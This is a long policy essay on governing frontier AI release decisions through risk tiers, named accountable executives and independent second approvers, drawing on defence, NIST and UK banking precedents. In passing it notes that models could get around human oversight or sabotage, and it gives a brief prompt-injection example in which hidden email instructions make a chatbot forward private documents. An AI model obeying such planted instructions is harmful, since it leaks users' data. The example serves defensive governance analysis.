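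The evidence about strong models can also be hard to judge. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Because of that uncertainty, the company published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model despite its conclusion. A judgement this uncertain should have a second approver, whether or not the model is for sale.

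OpenAI's framework allows a model to be approved for continued development and internal use if its residual risk is acceptable. However, it covers internal models only in some cases, and only for the risk that they will get around human oversight. That is probably the most important internal risk, but an employee could also misuse a strong model, particularly if the internal version has fewer filters.

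The best objection to requiring approval is that people have to use a model to find out whether it is dangerous. If safety testers had to wait for a full review, the approvers would have to decide without evidence. The military standard's concept of "event risk" helps here. It is the risk from a specified version of a system during a specified event, such as a test, and someone can accept it for that event alone. Since 2007, the Pentagon has required risks to be accepted before anyone is exposed to them, including during tests. An AI developer could likewise approve a few weeks of isolated testing by a small team, then require a new, more senior approval before staff connect the model to the company's code.

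### Sorting four decisions

Suppose a developer sorts decisions into three tiers. A product manager can approve tier 1 decisions alone. Tier 2 decisions need approval from the accountable executive for the product and a second approver of equal rank. For tier 3 decisions, the chief executive is the accountable executive, and the second approver must be someone the chief executive cannot overrule on the matter. The developer might also involve its board, as Anthropic does with some decisions.

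The starting tier depends on the worst credible harm, totaled across everyone it could affect. A decision starts in tier 1 if a correction or refund would fix the harm, in tier 2 if it could cause serious injuries or large losses, and in tier 3 if it could kill dozens of people. It moves up one tier if the company could not undo the effects, and another if the tests cannot rule out harm as severe as the next tier's, up to a maximum of tier 3.

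| Decision | Worst credible harm | Starting tier | Hard to undo? | Weak evidence? | Final tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add email summaries to a public chatbot | Users misread minor messages | 1 | No | No | 1 |
| Let staff use a stronger, unreleased model to write code | Hidden flaws in the company's safeguards | 2 | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Release the model from the opening example | Help with a biological weapon | 3 | Yes | Yes | 3 |
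| Publish the weights of a small, older model | Spam and petty fraud | 1 | Yes | No | 2 |

The email feature stays in tier 1 even though it has millions of users, because the company can switch it off within an hour and the harm is slight. If the chatbot could also send emails, an attacker might hide instructions in a message to make the chatbot forward private documents. That version would start in tier 2, so the company has to sort the feature again, even if the engineers consider the change small.

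The internal model is in a higher tier than the older model's published weights, even though nobody can recall the weights, because the older model has been public for a year, thousands of people have tried to misuse it, and the company knows fairly well what it can do. Publishing the weights of the model in the opening example would be in tier 3. It would also need new evidence, because the results showing that outsiders rarely get past the filters don't apply to a copy without filters. The tier determines only who decides, and the approvers may well refuse to allow publication.

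These ratings involve judgement, and the team proposing a release will usually prefer a lower rating. The second approver should therefore be able to move any decision up a tier without anyone's permission. Teams could also split a risky change into several that look harmless, so the company should rate related changes together.

Changes to safeguards should have their own rule. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports such a rule from September 2026, which requires human review and approval of any AI-generated change to security- or safety-critical functions. The rule depends on what the code does, so it covers even a one-line change to a critical function. A developer could similarly put any loosening of a safeguard in tier 2 or above.

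### The cost of delay

Requiring a second approval for too many changes causes delays even when the approvers do their work well. If each of the company's 400 changes waited three days for a second signature, they would wait a total of 1,200 days a year, and engineers would look for ways around the rule. If 380 of the changes were in tier 1 and needed no second signature, the second approver could spend four days on each of the other 20, for a total of 80 days.

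One person should be able to tighten a safeguard or withdraw a model, because waiting for a second approver can be dangerous. If outsiders find a way past a filter on Friday evening, for example, the company shouldn't need two executives to block it. A stricter filter might stop a doctor from getting an answer to a legitimate question, but the company can correct that on Monday. Loosening the safeguard again should still need the usual approvals.

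ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo in September 2026 to speed up approval of equipment that stops hostile drones. Under the memo, commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The military services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. If testing indicates low or manageable risk, approvers are to issue interim or time-limited approvals while the longer paperwork continues. Every barrier to approval must have an owner and a deadline.

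The case for speed is stronger for drone defences than for most AI releases, because a base without them is exposed to attack while it waits. Delaying a chatbot mainly means lost sales for the developer and some inconvenience for its users. Speed matters more for a model that helps hospitals find security flaws before attackers do, and its approvers should have an estimate of the harm from waiting. Reusing earlier reviews is sensible for AI too, if the company is strict about what counts as the same system and treats a model with further training as a different one, even if it keeps its name.

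Under the memo, anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to a central task force. Making people justify a refusal is reasonable, but if approvals needed no explanation, a tired approver would find it easier to say yes. An AI developer should ask for written reasons for both approvals and refusals.

The memo also requires the person who made a request to notify the defence secretary's office if an approver has not responded after 30 days. A developer would want a much shorter limit, perhaps five working days for tier 2, but it should keep the principle that an unanswered request goes to someone more senior and never counts as approved.

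## Naming the executive who accepts the risk

The tier of a decision determines how senior its approvers must be, but not who they are. Suppose the developer in the opening example releases its model, and a year later a regulator asks who accepted the risk that the model would help someone build a biological weapon. A good answer would include a person's name, the post they held and the date they signed. A company that has never considered this is more likely to answer "the leadership team".

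That answer may well be honest. Eight executives discussed the release for half an hour and went ahead because nobody objected. But the head of product was relying on the head of safety, who assumed that the lawyers had read the outside testers' report. Each of the eight can truthfully say that the others seemed satisfied. Also, if three of them leave within a year, the leadership team will still exist, but it may no longer include anyone who understood the evidence.

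Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards described the same problem after the financial crisis in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013). Senior bankers had avoided responsibility for failures by claiming ignorance or pointing to group decisions.

Group discussion is still useful, and the company can keep it as long as the named executive has the power to stop the release. But if eight people really made the decision, naming one executive misrepresents who made it. If the named executive couldn't delay the release by a month without anyone's permission, the company has named the wrong person.

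### Role binding, step by step

The company starts by defining the class of risk. "Risks from AI" is too broad, because it would cover both a faulty email summary and a biological weapon. A workable class might be "external release of any tier 3 model, or any loosening of its safeguards". Each decision should belong to only one class, and staff should be able to tell which. Some cases will still be unclear, such as a model that a hospital chain runs on its own servers, which is partly a release to a customer and partly a handover of the weights. A simple default is to send such cases to the chief executive.

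Next, the company assigns each class of risk to one role. The person in that role needs enough control over money and staff to order more tests or postpone a launch. A head of communications, for example, could sign the form but do little about the risk.

The company then records who holds the role in a register. Each entry should give the person's name, the date they took over, and a signature showing that they agreed to be accountable. Without that signature, an executive might learn only after an accident that they were accountable for the risk. The company should keep old entries so that an investigator can see who held the role on the day of a particular release.

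An accountable executive cannot read every test log, so other people can gather the evidence, question the testers and draft the acceptance record. But the executive should not be able to delegate the acceptance itself. If the chief executive could pass tier 3 decisions to a product manager, tier 3 would no longer ensure that a senior executive had accepted the risk.

Executives also fall ill and take holidays, so each needs a named deputy who receives the same papers. The deputy must not be the second approver, or one person could give both approvals. It also makes sense to limit what deputies can do. For the first two weeks of an absence, for example, a deputy might be able to refuse a release or tighten a safeguard but not accept a new tier 3 risk, since a launch can usually wait that long.

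If the executive resigns and there is no deputy, authority should move up to someone more senior, never down to whoever is available. Britain's rules for senior bankers have long allowed a stand-in to cover an unexpected or temporary absence for up to 12 weeks without the regulator's approval. An AI developer could use a similar limit, after which it would accept no new risks in that class until it had filled the post. Ending all existing acceptances at once could cut off a hospital that depends on a model, so a more senior executive could take them over in the meantime to ensure that someone answers for them.

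Finally, the outgoing executive hands over a list of the risks they accepted, the conditions attached and any doubts they still have. The doubts are probably the most valuable part because they may not appear in any formal record. The incoming executive then has a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to adopt each acceptance or reopen it.

### Four responsibilities in the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) contains the most detailed scheme written for AI developers for assigning responsibility for risk. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define who is responsible for managing systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most advanced models. It divides this work into four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that signatories can adopt to be presumed compliant.

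| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should hold it | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body | One board member may hold it |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the business that may create the risk, such as the head of research or head of product | No special rule |
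| Support and monitoring | Helping with and checking risk management, including conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run that business | At least one executive, with no explicit ban on also running that business |
| Assurance | Giving the board or another independent body assurance that the process is adequate | A party such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate | The board assesses the process periodically |

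The owner is the executive whose business creates the risk, so that the person who wants the launch also has to deal with its consequences. If a head of safety owned the risk instead, the head of product would be free to create risks that somebody else had to answer for.

The executive who supports and monitors the process must not also run the business that creates the risk. For example, if a vice president for safety also led the training of the company's next model, finding a serious danger in the risk assessment would delay their own project. Even if they were sincere, they might give the model the benefit of every doubt. A company with thirty employees may have nobody else for the job, which presumably explains the looser rule for smaller firms, but the conflict of interest is the same.

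Measure 8.1 does not settle who accepts the risk of a particular release. It lets several executives share ownership of the risk, so the heads of research and product could each think the other had the final say. It also doesn't give the monitoring executive a veto. A developer that follows it still has to name the executive who accepts the risk and decide whether a second person can block the release. So does a company that follows ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems.

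The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they can show that they do in other ways.

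### American state laws

American state laws require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), puts its main duties on large frontier developers, which have revenues above $500 million a year and train models using more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework describing its approach to catastrophic risk, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The framework must cover the company's internal governance practices and how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. The law does not require the company to name the person who makes that decision.

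New York's RAISE Act originally went further by requiring developers to designate senior compliance personnel in a published safety protocol, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, replaced the protocol with a framework much like California's and dropped the requirement to designate senior personnel.

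The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does require a large developer to name a main contact and two backups in a disclosure statement, and to renew the statement after any material change to the information. But the main contact's job is to receive questions from officials, which a junior lawyer with no say over releases could do. The law therefore doesn't make any particular person accountable for the risk.

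A developer could still name an accountable executive in its framework, and could then be penalized for breaking that commitment. If a large developer fails to follow its own framework, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Unfortunately, these penalties also give cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises companies to assign an owner to each commitment anyway, and to keep evidence of how their risk assessments influenced decisions.

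Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) reports that the law also requires a description of internal governance, but adds yearly audits by independent third parties from 2028. An auditor could notice that a framework names no decision-maker, or that someone other than the named person has been making the decisions.

### The US government's authorising officials

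US federal agencies have a stricter system for the security and privacy of their computers. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) makes an authorising official responsible for deciding whether to accept the risk. The related security control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CA-6*, requires an agency to assign a senior official to this role, and that official must authorise a system before it starts operating.

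*CA-6 Authorization* describes authorisation as an explicit acceptance of risk to the organisation, individuals, other organisations and the nation. The official who accepts the risk must oversee the system's budget or be responsible for the work the system supports. An official who controls neither would find it hard to fix a problem. Authorising officials must also be federal employees, so an agency cannot hire a contractor to accept its risks. An AI developer could likewise rule out consultants and outside testers. It could also rule out its own AI agents, which could not meaningfully answer for a form they signed.

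Authorising officials can appoint a designated representative to do much of the work. NIST allows the representative to approve a system's security category, which reflects how much harm a breach could do. But the representative cannot make the authorisation decision or sign it, because signing means accepting the risk. An AI developer should be more careful about delegating approval of the category, because in the tier system whoever rates a decision also determines who has to approve it.

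NIST also allows joint authorisation, in which two or more officials accept the risk of the same system. It is most useful for systems that several organisations share. When the officials belong to a single organisation, NIST says the second official makes the decision more independent, and it treats the arrangement as a form of dual authorisation. This is closer to two-person approval than anything in the state laws. However, two officials who share a system may both need it to start on time, and then the second signature adds little independence.

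### Britain's senior bankers and the TSB migration

The UK introduced its Senior Managers Regime for banks in March 2016, partly in response to the parliamentary commission. Regulators must approve the people who hold the most senior posts, and each of these managers has a statement of responsibilities describing what they answer for. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, the regulator has to show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps, but not that the manager caused the problem or knew about it.

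The case of Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, shows how this works. TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, still ran its computer systems on a platform belonging to its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB, the plan was to move the systems to a platform built by SABIS, Sabadell's technology subsidiary. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) describes what happened next.

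Abarca's responsibilities were unusually clear. His statement of responsibilities included designing and managing the migration, and TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that "migration causes operational instability or a degradation in resilience and poor customer outcomes". He shared responsibility for outsourcing with another senior manager, but they had divided it in writing, and he was responsible for the relationship with SABIS.

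TSB first planned to migrate in November 2017. Abarca was instrumental in postponing the migration, but the work soon fell behind the new plan too. TSB departed from some of its testing principles to meet the new date. SABIS had also had problems with each of the smaller services it had already switched over, but Abarca did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could handle the rest.

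On 5 April 2018, SABIS sent TSB a letter expressing confidence that the platform was ready. Some tests were still unfinished, and parts of the letter described what SABIS and its suppliers expected to happen rather than what they had done. The suppliers' statements contained caveats, and Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined them critically. He then signed an attestation for the memo that recommended going ahead. In its one paragraph on SABIS, he said he was satisfied that the letter could be relied on, but did not explain why. He did not attach the letter, and it was not in the board's papers.

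The migration took place over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data moved successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and the disruption affected all 550 branches. Some problems lasted for months. The regulator fined TSB £18.9 million, reduced from £27 million because it settled, and fined Abarca £81,620, reduced from £116,600 for the same reason.

The regulator faulted him for not taking reasonable steps to get enough assurance from SABIS, not simply for the failed migration. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the senior managers certification regime* notes the finding that he should not have assured the board in the way he did. An executive accepting an AI risk could easily make the same mistake. The company that built a filter might send a letter saying that it expects the filter to pass the remaining tests, and the executive might tell the board that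 the filter works. Before signing, the executive should ask which tests are finished, read the suppliers' caveats and attach the letter.

Clear responsibilities made it possible to hold someone to account but did not prevent the failure. Enforcement was also slow. The fine came five years after the migration, and an AI developer might release a dozen models in that time.

British regulators have mostly applied the same regime to AI instead of creating a new role for it. The Financial Conduct Authority's *AI Update* (2024) treats senior managers' existing duties as covering a firm's use of AI. The House of Commons Treasury Committee thought this left too much unclear. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), it asked the authority to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI harms customers. That level is hard to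 set because even a model's developers may be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. A manager could reasonably show that they had commissioned good tests and acted on the results, but not that they understood everything the model might do.

### Duty holders after the Nimrod crash

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's design had contained a serious fire risk for decades.

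The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had recently prepared a safety case, a document meant to identify the aircraft's hazards and show that they were under control. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent one would have revealed the danger. Many people involved assumed that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for so long, and they left many of the hazards unresolved. Senior staff had delegated too much of the work to a less experienced colleague. When the project team dealt with the outstanding hazards, it wrongly classed the fire risk as tolerable, and the aircraft kept flying.

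The ministry responded by creating an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, and making certain commanders duty holders, who are personally responsible for the risk to life from the flying under their command. They sit at three levels, roughly from the commander of an air station to the head of the service. Duty holders must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable and then judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. If they can't make it tolerable with the money and people they have, they must refer it to the next level or stop the flying.

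This escalation rule would suit AI developers well. Without it, a head of product who needs three more months of work on the filters but has no budget for it might accept the risk just because there seems to be no alternative. Under a similar rule, they would have to refuse the release or pass the problem to the chief executive, who could provide the money.

An AI executive also differs from a duty holder such as a station commander, who is responsible for the lives of a crew they may see every day. An executive who releases a language model will probably never meet the people it might hurt, so putting their name on the form has to create a sense of responsibility that the commander would feel anyway. The duty-holder system looks sensible, but it is hard to say how much safety it has added by itself, because the ministry set up the new regulator at about the same time.

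### Whether naming a person changes behaviour

Psychologists have studied accountability by telling some participants, but not others, that they will have to justify their judgements. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability sometimes reduced errors, sometimes had no effect and sometimes made the errors worse.

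Accountability worked best when people learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain themselves to an audience. They thought most self-critically when they did not know what the audience wanted to hear, and when they expected it to be well informed, interested in accuracy, and more concerned with how they reached the decision than with how it turned out. They also had to regard the audience's questions as legitimate.

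When people knew what the audience wanted, they tended to move towards that view. If they had already committed themselves to a decision, they often put their effort into defending it. An executive who answers to a board that badly wants a launch may therefore become better at justifying the launch but not at judging the risk. Naming the executive halfway through testing, after they have promised customers a date, would be even worse.

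Accountability for results can also backfire. In an experiment by Simonson and Staw, covered in the review, people who expected to be judged on how they made decisions put less money into a failing product than people who expected to be judged on the results. The UK's reasonable-steps test fits this finding because it judges managers on what they did with the information they had. An AI developer could adopt the same standard by promising not to punish an executive who examined the evidence properly if a model later causes harm, and to punish one who didn't even if nothing goes wrong. The second promise is harder to keep because companies rarely investigate successful launches.

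Most of these experiments used students making hypothetical choices, so they are a better guide to when accountability helps than to how much. There is less evidence from real companies. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated its own regime in 2020, the great majority of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved people's behaviour. This is only mildly encouraging, because the firms were answering their own regulator and there was no comparison group of similar banks outside the regime. In the flight simulator study, telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference.

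### Scapegoats and excessive caution

Critics of naming individuals worry that companies will use the named person as a scapegoat. Executive and board committees governed the TSB migration, and the bank's parent wanted it done, yet the notice singles out one man. A company might even prefer to have one person blamed, since it could dismiss that executive and keep the budget and deadlines that caused the problem.

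The TSB case only partly supports this worry. The regulator fined the bank more than 200 times as much as it fined Abarca, so naming him did not let the company escape punishment. But the risk of scapegoating is much greater where an executive has responsibility without power. Measure 8.2 of the EU Code requires signatories to provide suitable staff, money, information and computing resources to the people responsible for systemic risk. An executive should be able to refuse the role without these resources, and should keep a copy of any request the company turns down. If the board overrules the executive and orders a release, the record should name the board members who did so.

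Named executives may also become too cautious, because they take the blame for a harmful release but get little credit for a useful one. Tetlock and Boettger found some support for this in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims* (1994). Participants acted as drug regulators deciding on a medicine that would help many patients but harm some. Those who expected to justify their decision were more reluctant to allow a drug that was not already on the market, and more inclined to postpone the decision or pass it to someone else. This is another reason to give executives an estimate of the harm from waiting, and to ask for written reasons when they refuse.

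With very large risks, though, the problem may be too little caution. Suppose an executive would get a $200,000 bonus for launching on time, and would lose $5 million in future earnings if the model caused a disaster. An executive who considered only their own money would launch whenever the chance of disaster was below 4%. Suppose also that launching on time is worth $20 million to the company and its users. If the disaster would do $50 million of harm, the launch is worthwhile at any probability below 40%, so the executive's 4% threshold is ten times too strict. If it would do $10 billion of harm, the launch is worthwhile only below 0.2%, so the threshold is twenty times too lax.

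Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains why people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. Conscience makes up some of the difference, since most executives would be horrified to have helped cause a mass killing. But an executive can lose only their career, savings and freedom, so harsher penalties would soon stop helping. They would also make the executive even more reluctant to approve ordinary products. For tier 3 decisions, a company therefore can't rely on the executive's fear of blame and needs a second approver who gains nothing from the launch.

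## Giving the second approver independence and power

A second approver who gains nothing from the launch still offers little protection if the chief executive can ignore their refusal. AI developers differ widely in how they handle independence and power, and most of their published policies don't make clear who could stop a release the chief executive wanted.

### Two approvals at Anthropic

Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Both must approve, so either can presumably block a plan that depends on the report, although the policy does not explicitly grant a veto.

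The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect most of the board, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They also receive the report and the internal criticism, so they can at least see what the two approvers knew.

The board and the trust must give their own approval when marginal risk analysis (the comparison with competitors' models) plays a major role in the case for going ahead. This extra scrutiny is sensible, but the policy does not specify who decides whether the analysis plays a major role. If the chief executive and the officer decide, they also control whether anyone else has to approve.

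Anthropic may release several models between Risk Reports. The officer's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions, but the policy has no separate procedure requiring both signatures on a release that the last report did not anticipate. A company copying this arrangement should require both approvals for each release.

### One decision-maker at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions, including whether to accept residual risk. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence about a model's abilities and safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards. But the group only advises, because the leadership can decide without it and it has no power to "filibuster".

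The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. In September 2024, OpenAI also said that the committee and the board could delay a launch until their safety concerns were addressed. But OpenAI can release a model without the directors' approval. If they don't ask the right question in time, the model is released, and reversing the decision later would not help if the weights had been published.

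OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements. The new document makes the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI (2026) describes the 2025 framework as still the foundation of its approach and refers readers to it for details of who decides on a deployment.

### Six other developers

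Most other companies publish less about who decides. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the safety policies of 12 developers for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They often found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The last six rows of the table rely on their reading of the policies.

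| Developer | Who decides | Who can block | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary case | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Either of them, presumably | Board and trust, after approval |
| Anthropic, case resting largely on marginal risk | The same two, plus the board and the trust | Any of the four | At least 200 staff see the full report, and the public sees a redacted one |
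| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designate | The board, by stepping in; the advisory group cannot | The board's safety committee has "visibility"; staff can ask for a summary |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Unclear | Government authorities, in some serious cases |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives | Unclear | The public, about a model's abilities and risk classification |
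| Meta | A leadership team | Unclear | The public, through documents about each model |
| Amazon | Senior leadership | Unclear | The head of model development, the chief security officer and lawyers, if a model crosses a danger threshold |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | Law enforcement, if the company chooses |
| G42 | A governance board of four officials oversees the process; the final say is unclear | Unclear | Its executive committee, at least every six months, and the government of the United Arab Emirates |

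Receiving a report that a model is dangerous does not give anyone the power to stop it. A reader could easily mistake Amazon's list of report recipients for a list of people with a veto, because it includes the chief security officer, who would make a plausible second approver for the head of model development.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that might review a decision. Version 3.0 replaced their names with the less specific phrase in the table. The company may still use the same councils, but outsiders can no longer tell which one to ask.

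### What SaferAI found in 12 frameworks

Stelling and colleagues assessed the 12 companies that had published a safety framework, as promised at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Firm commitments scored higher than statements that the company "may" do something. One researcher made the first assessment of the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

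The median score for governance was 20%. Anthropic scored highest with 49%, followed by G42 with 38% and OpenAI with 35%, while Google DeepMind scored 12% and Cohere 7%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every governance criterion would score 75%. That gap was wider than in any other area of the study, possibly because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries but still have to invent ways of measuring AI risks. If so, most developers could improve their governance quickly.

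| What the researchers looked for | Best score | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Named owners for risks | Microsoft, 75% | Nine companies scored 25% or less |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Eight scored zero |
| A risk committee of managers | G42, 90% | Nine scored zero |
| An advisory committee | OpenAI, 90% | The next best scored 25% |
| People whose job is to challenge management | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | Seven scored 10% or less |

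A company can have both a risk officer and an advisory committee, but OpenAI, which had the best committee, scored zero for a risk officer. Anthropic had the best risk officer but scored only 10% for an advisory committee, because it asked for feedback without keeping a standing group to give it.

These scores measure what companies have written down, so a developer with a vague public policy would score badly even if its private practices were careful, and one with detailed promises would score well even if it ignored them. The researchers checked whether a process existed, not whether it was good. Six companies scored 75% for their rules on whether to proceed with a model, including Anthropic, which requires two approvals, and OpenAI, which requires one. A high score therefore doesn't mean that anyone can block a release. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write G42's framework, so G42's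 second place deserves some caution.

Several frameworks changed during or after the study. xAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs while it was under way and lost marks for making their commitments vaguer. For example, xAI had promised to let outside experts test its safeguards, but in its later version it said only that it might show outsiders unredacted documents. Neither company clearly justified the changes.

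Anthropic's 49% is out of date because it is for version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025. Since then, the company has given the board and the trust their role in decisions based on marginal risk. In April 2026, it also gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewer. But the February 2026 rewrite dropped the promise to pause unilaterally, and the current text no longer includes an earlier commitment to develop procedures for safety incidents. A new score could be higher or lower. OpenAI has added a framework without changing who decides. The other companies' policies may also have changed since 2025.

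### Effective challenge

A second approver should provide what American bank regulators have called "effective challenge". In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance asking banks to apply it to the statistical models they use to price loans and estimate losses. They defined it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Regulators may have revised the text since then, but the idea does not depend on its legal status.

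A second approver needs good incentives, enough competence to ask useful questions, and enough influence to stop the company from releasing a model when they find a problem. Five more specific tests help to show whether an approver has all three.

If the chief executive reviews the second approver's performance, the approver has to consider how a refusal will affect their career. It is better for non-executive directors to set the approver's objectives and judge their work. The chief executive can still handle routine matters such as approving holidays.

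**Pay and equity.** A company can easily avoid paying the second approver a launch bonus. Shares are harder to avoid, because AI companies use them to pay almost everyone. The company can gauge the conflict of interest by estimating how much money the approver would lose by refusing a launch. If a three-month delay would cut the share price by 2%, an approver with $1 million in shares would lose $20,000, and one with $500 million would lose $10 million. To reduce this loss, the company could pay the approver mostly in cash or require them to sell their shares on a fixed schedule.

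A veto is worth little if the chief executive can replace the second approver with a friendlier one. The board should decide on both appointment and removal, after hearing from the approver, and record its reasons. A single fixed term of perhaps four years would also remove the approver's temptation to please whoever decides on renewal.

The second approver should have enough expertise to explain, without help, which test result would have changed their mind. They must also know enough to notice that a test could have missed a danger, though they don't need to have run the tests themselves.

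The second approver should have separate access to the evidence. If the accountable executive's staff write the only summary, they also choose which risks the approver considers. The approver should be able to see raw results, question testers in private and commission new tests from a budget that the executive cannot cut.

Hardly anyone will do well on all five. The people who best understand a model usually helped build it and own shares in the company, while an outsider with no stake may struggle to follow the evidence. The best compromise is probably to give an independent approver a small technical staff, because a company can supply expertise more easily than remove an insider's large shareholding.

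Anthropic has strict rules of this kind for the outside organisations that review its Risk Reports. These organisations must understand how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead. The organisations, their reviewers and the reviewers' superiors cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also cannot be close relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Anthropic has no comparable rules for its own Responsible Scaling Officer. It could hardly apply all the rules for outside reviewers to an employee, but they are a good starting point.

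### The tests applied to Anthropic

Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. Its current policy describes the role without naming who holds it, so outsiders cannot easily check whether Kaplan still does.

If Kaplan does, he easily passes the test of expertise. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) describes him as a theoretical physicist who has also published on machine learning and guides the company's long-term research. But he also oversees the development of its foundation models, along with other senior technical staff. He would therefore be checking the risks of models he was responsible for building, the conflict that the EU Code's Measure 8.1 tries to prevent.

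Kaplan's financial interest is also almost identical to that of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei held about 245 million shares at the end of September 2026 and Kaplan about 242 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which counts some stock options in these figures. Every dollar off the share price would cost Kaplan about $242 million on paper. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would reduce his personal loss to about $48 million. The pledge is admirable and probably weakens the financial incentive, but someone planning a large donation may still want it to be larger.

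Kaplan's position as a founder gives him unusual influence. The seven co-founders have one vote each in the company that holds 50.1% of the voting power on general shareholder matters, so Amodei has no more votes there than Kaplan. A hired risk officer would find it much harder to refuse a chief executive. However, the founders have worked together for at least five years and left OpenAI as a group, so they may share many assumptions. The r in the earlier formula could therefore be high even if Kaplan and Amodei are both sincere.

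The policy does not say whom the officer reports to, or who can appoint or remove them. It offers some indirect protection, since the chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy and the board approves them. Amodei therefore could not abolish the second approval alone, but a new officer could propose the change with him, and it would take effect if the board agreed.

The officer's other duties add to the problem, since they include implementing the policy, interpreting it and receiving reports of violations. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them. Under the current version, the officer does both. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting staff send reports to an executive who does not work for the officer, and by also sending complaints about the officer to a director.

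The Long-Term Benefit Trust has much better incentives. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect and remove a majority of the directors, but cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, however, the commentator thezvi interprets the company's share-sale filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He says it looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

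The criticism about expertise seems fair. The trust's chair, Neil Shah, comes from global health, and Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Bernanke has seen what happens when institutions misjudge their own risks, but he would need help to judge whether a filter could stop a determined biologist. The trust's power to request an outside review could provide that help.

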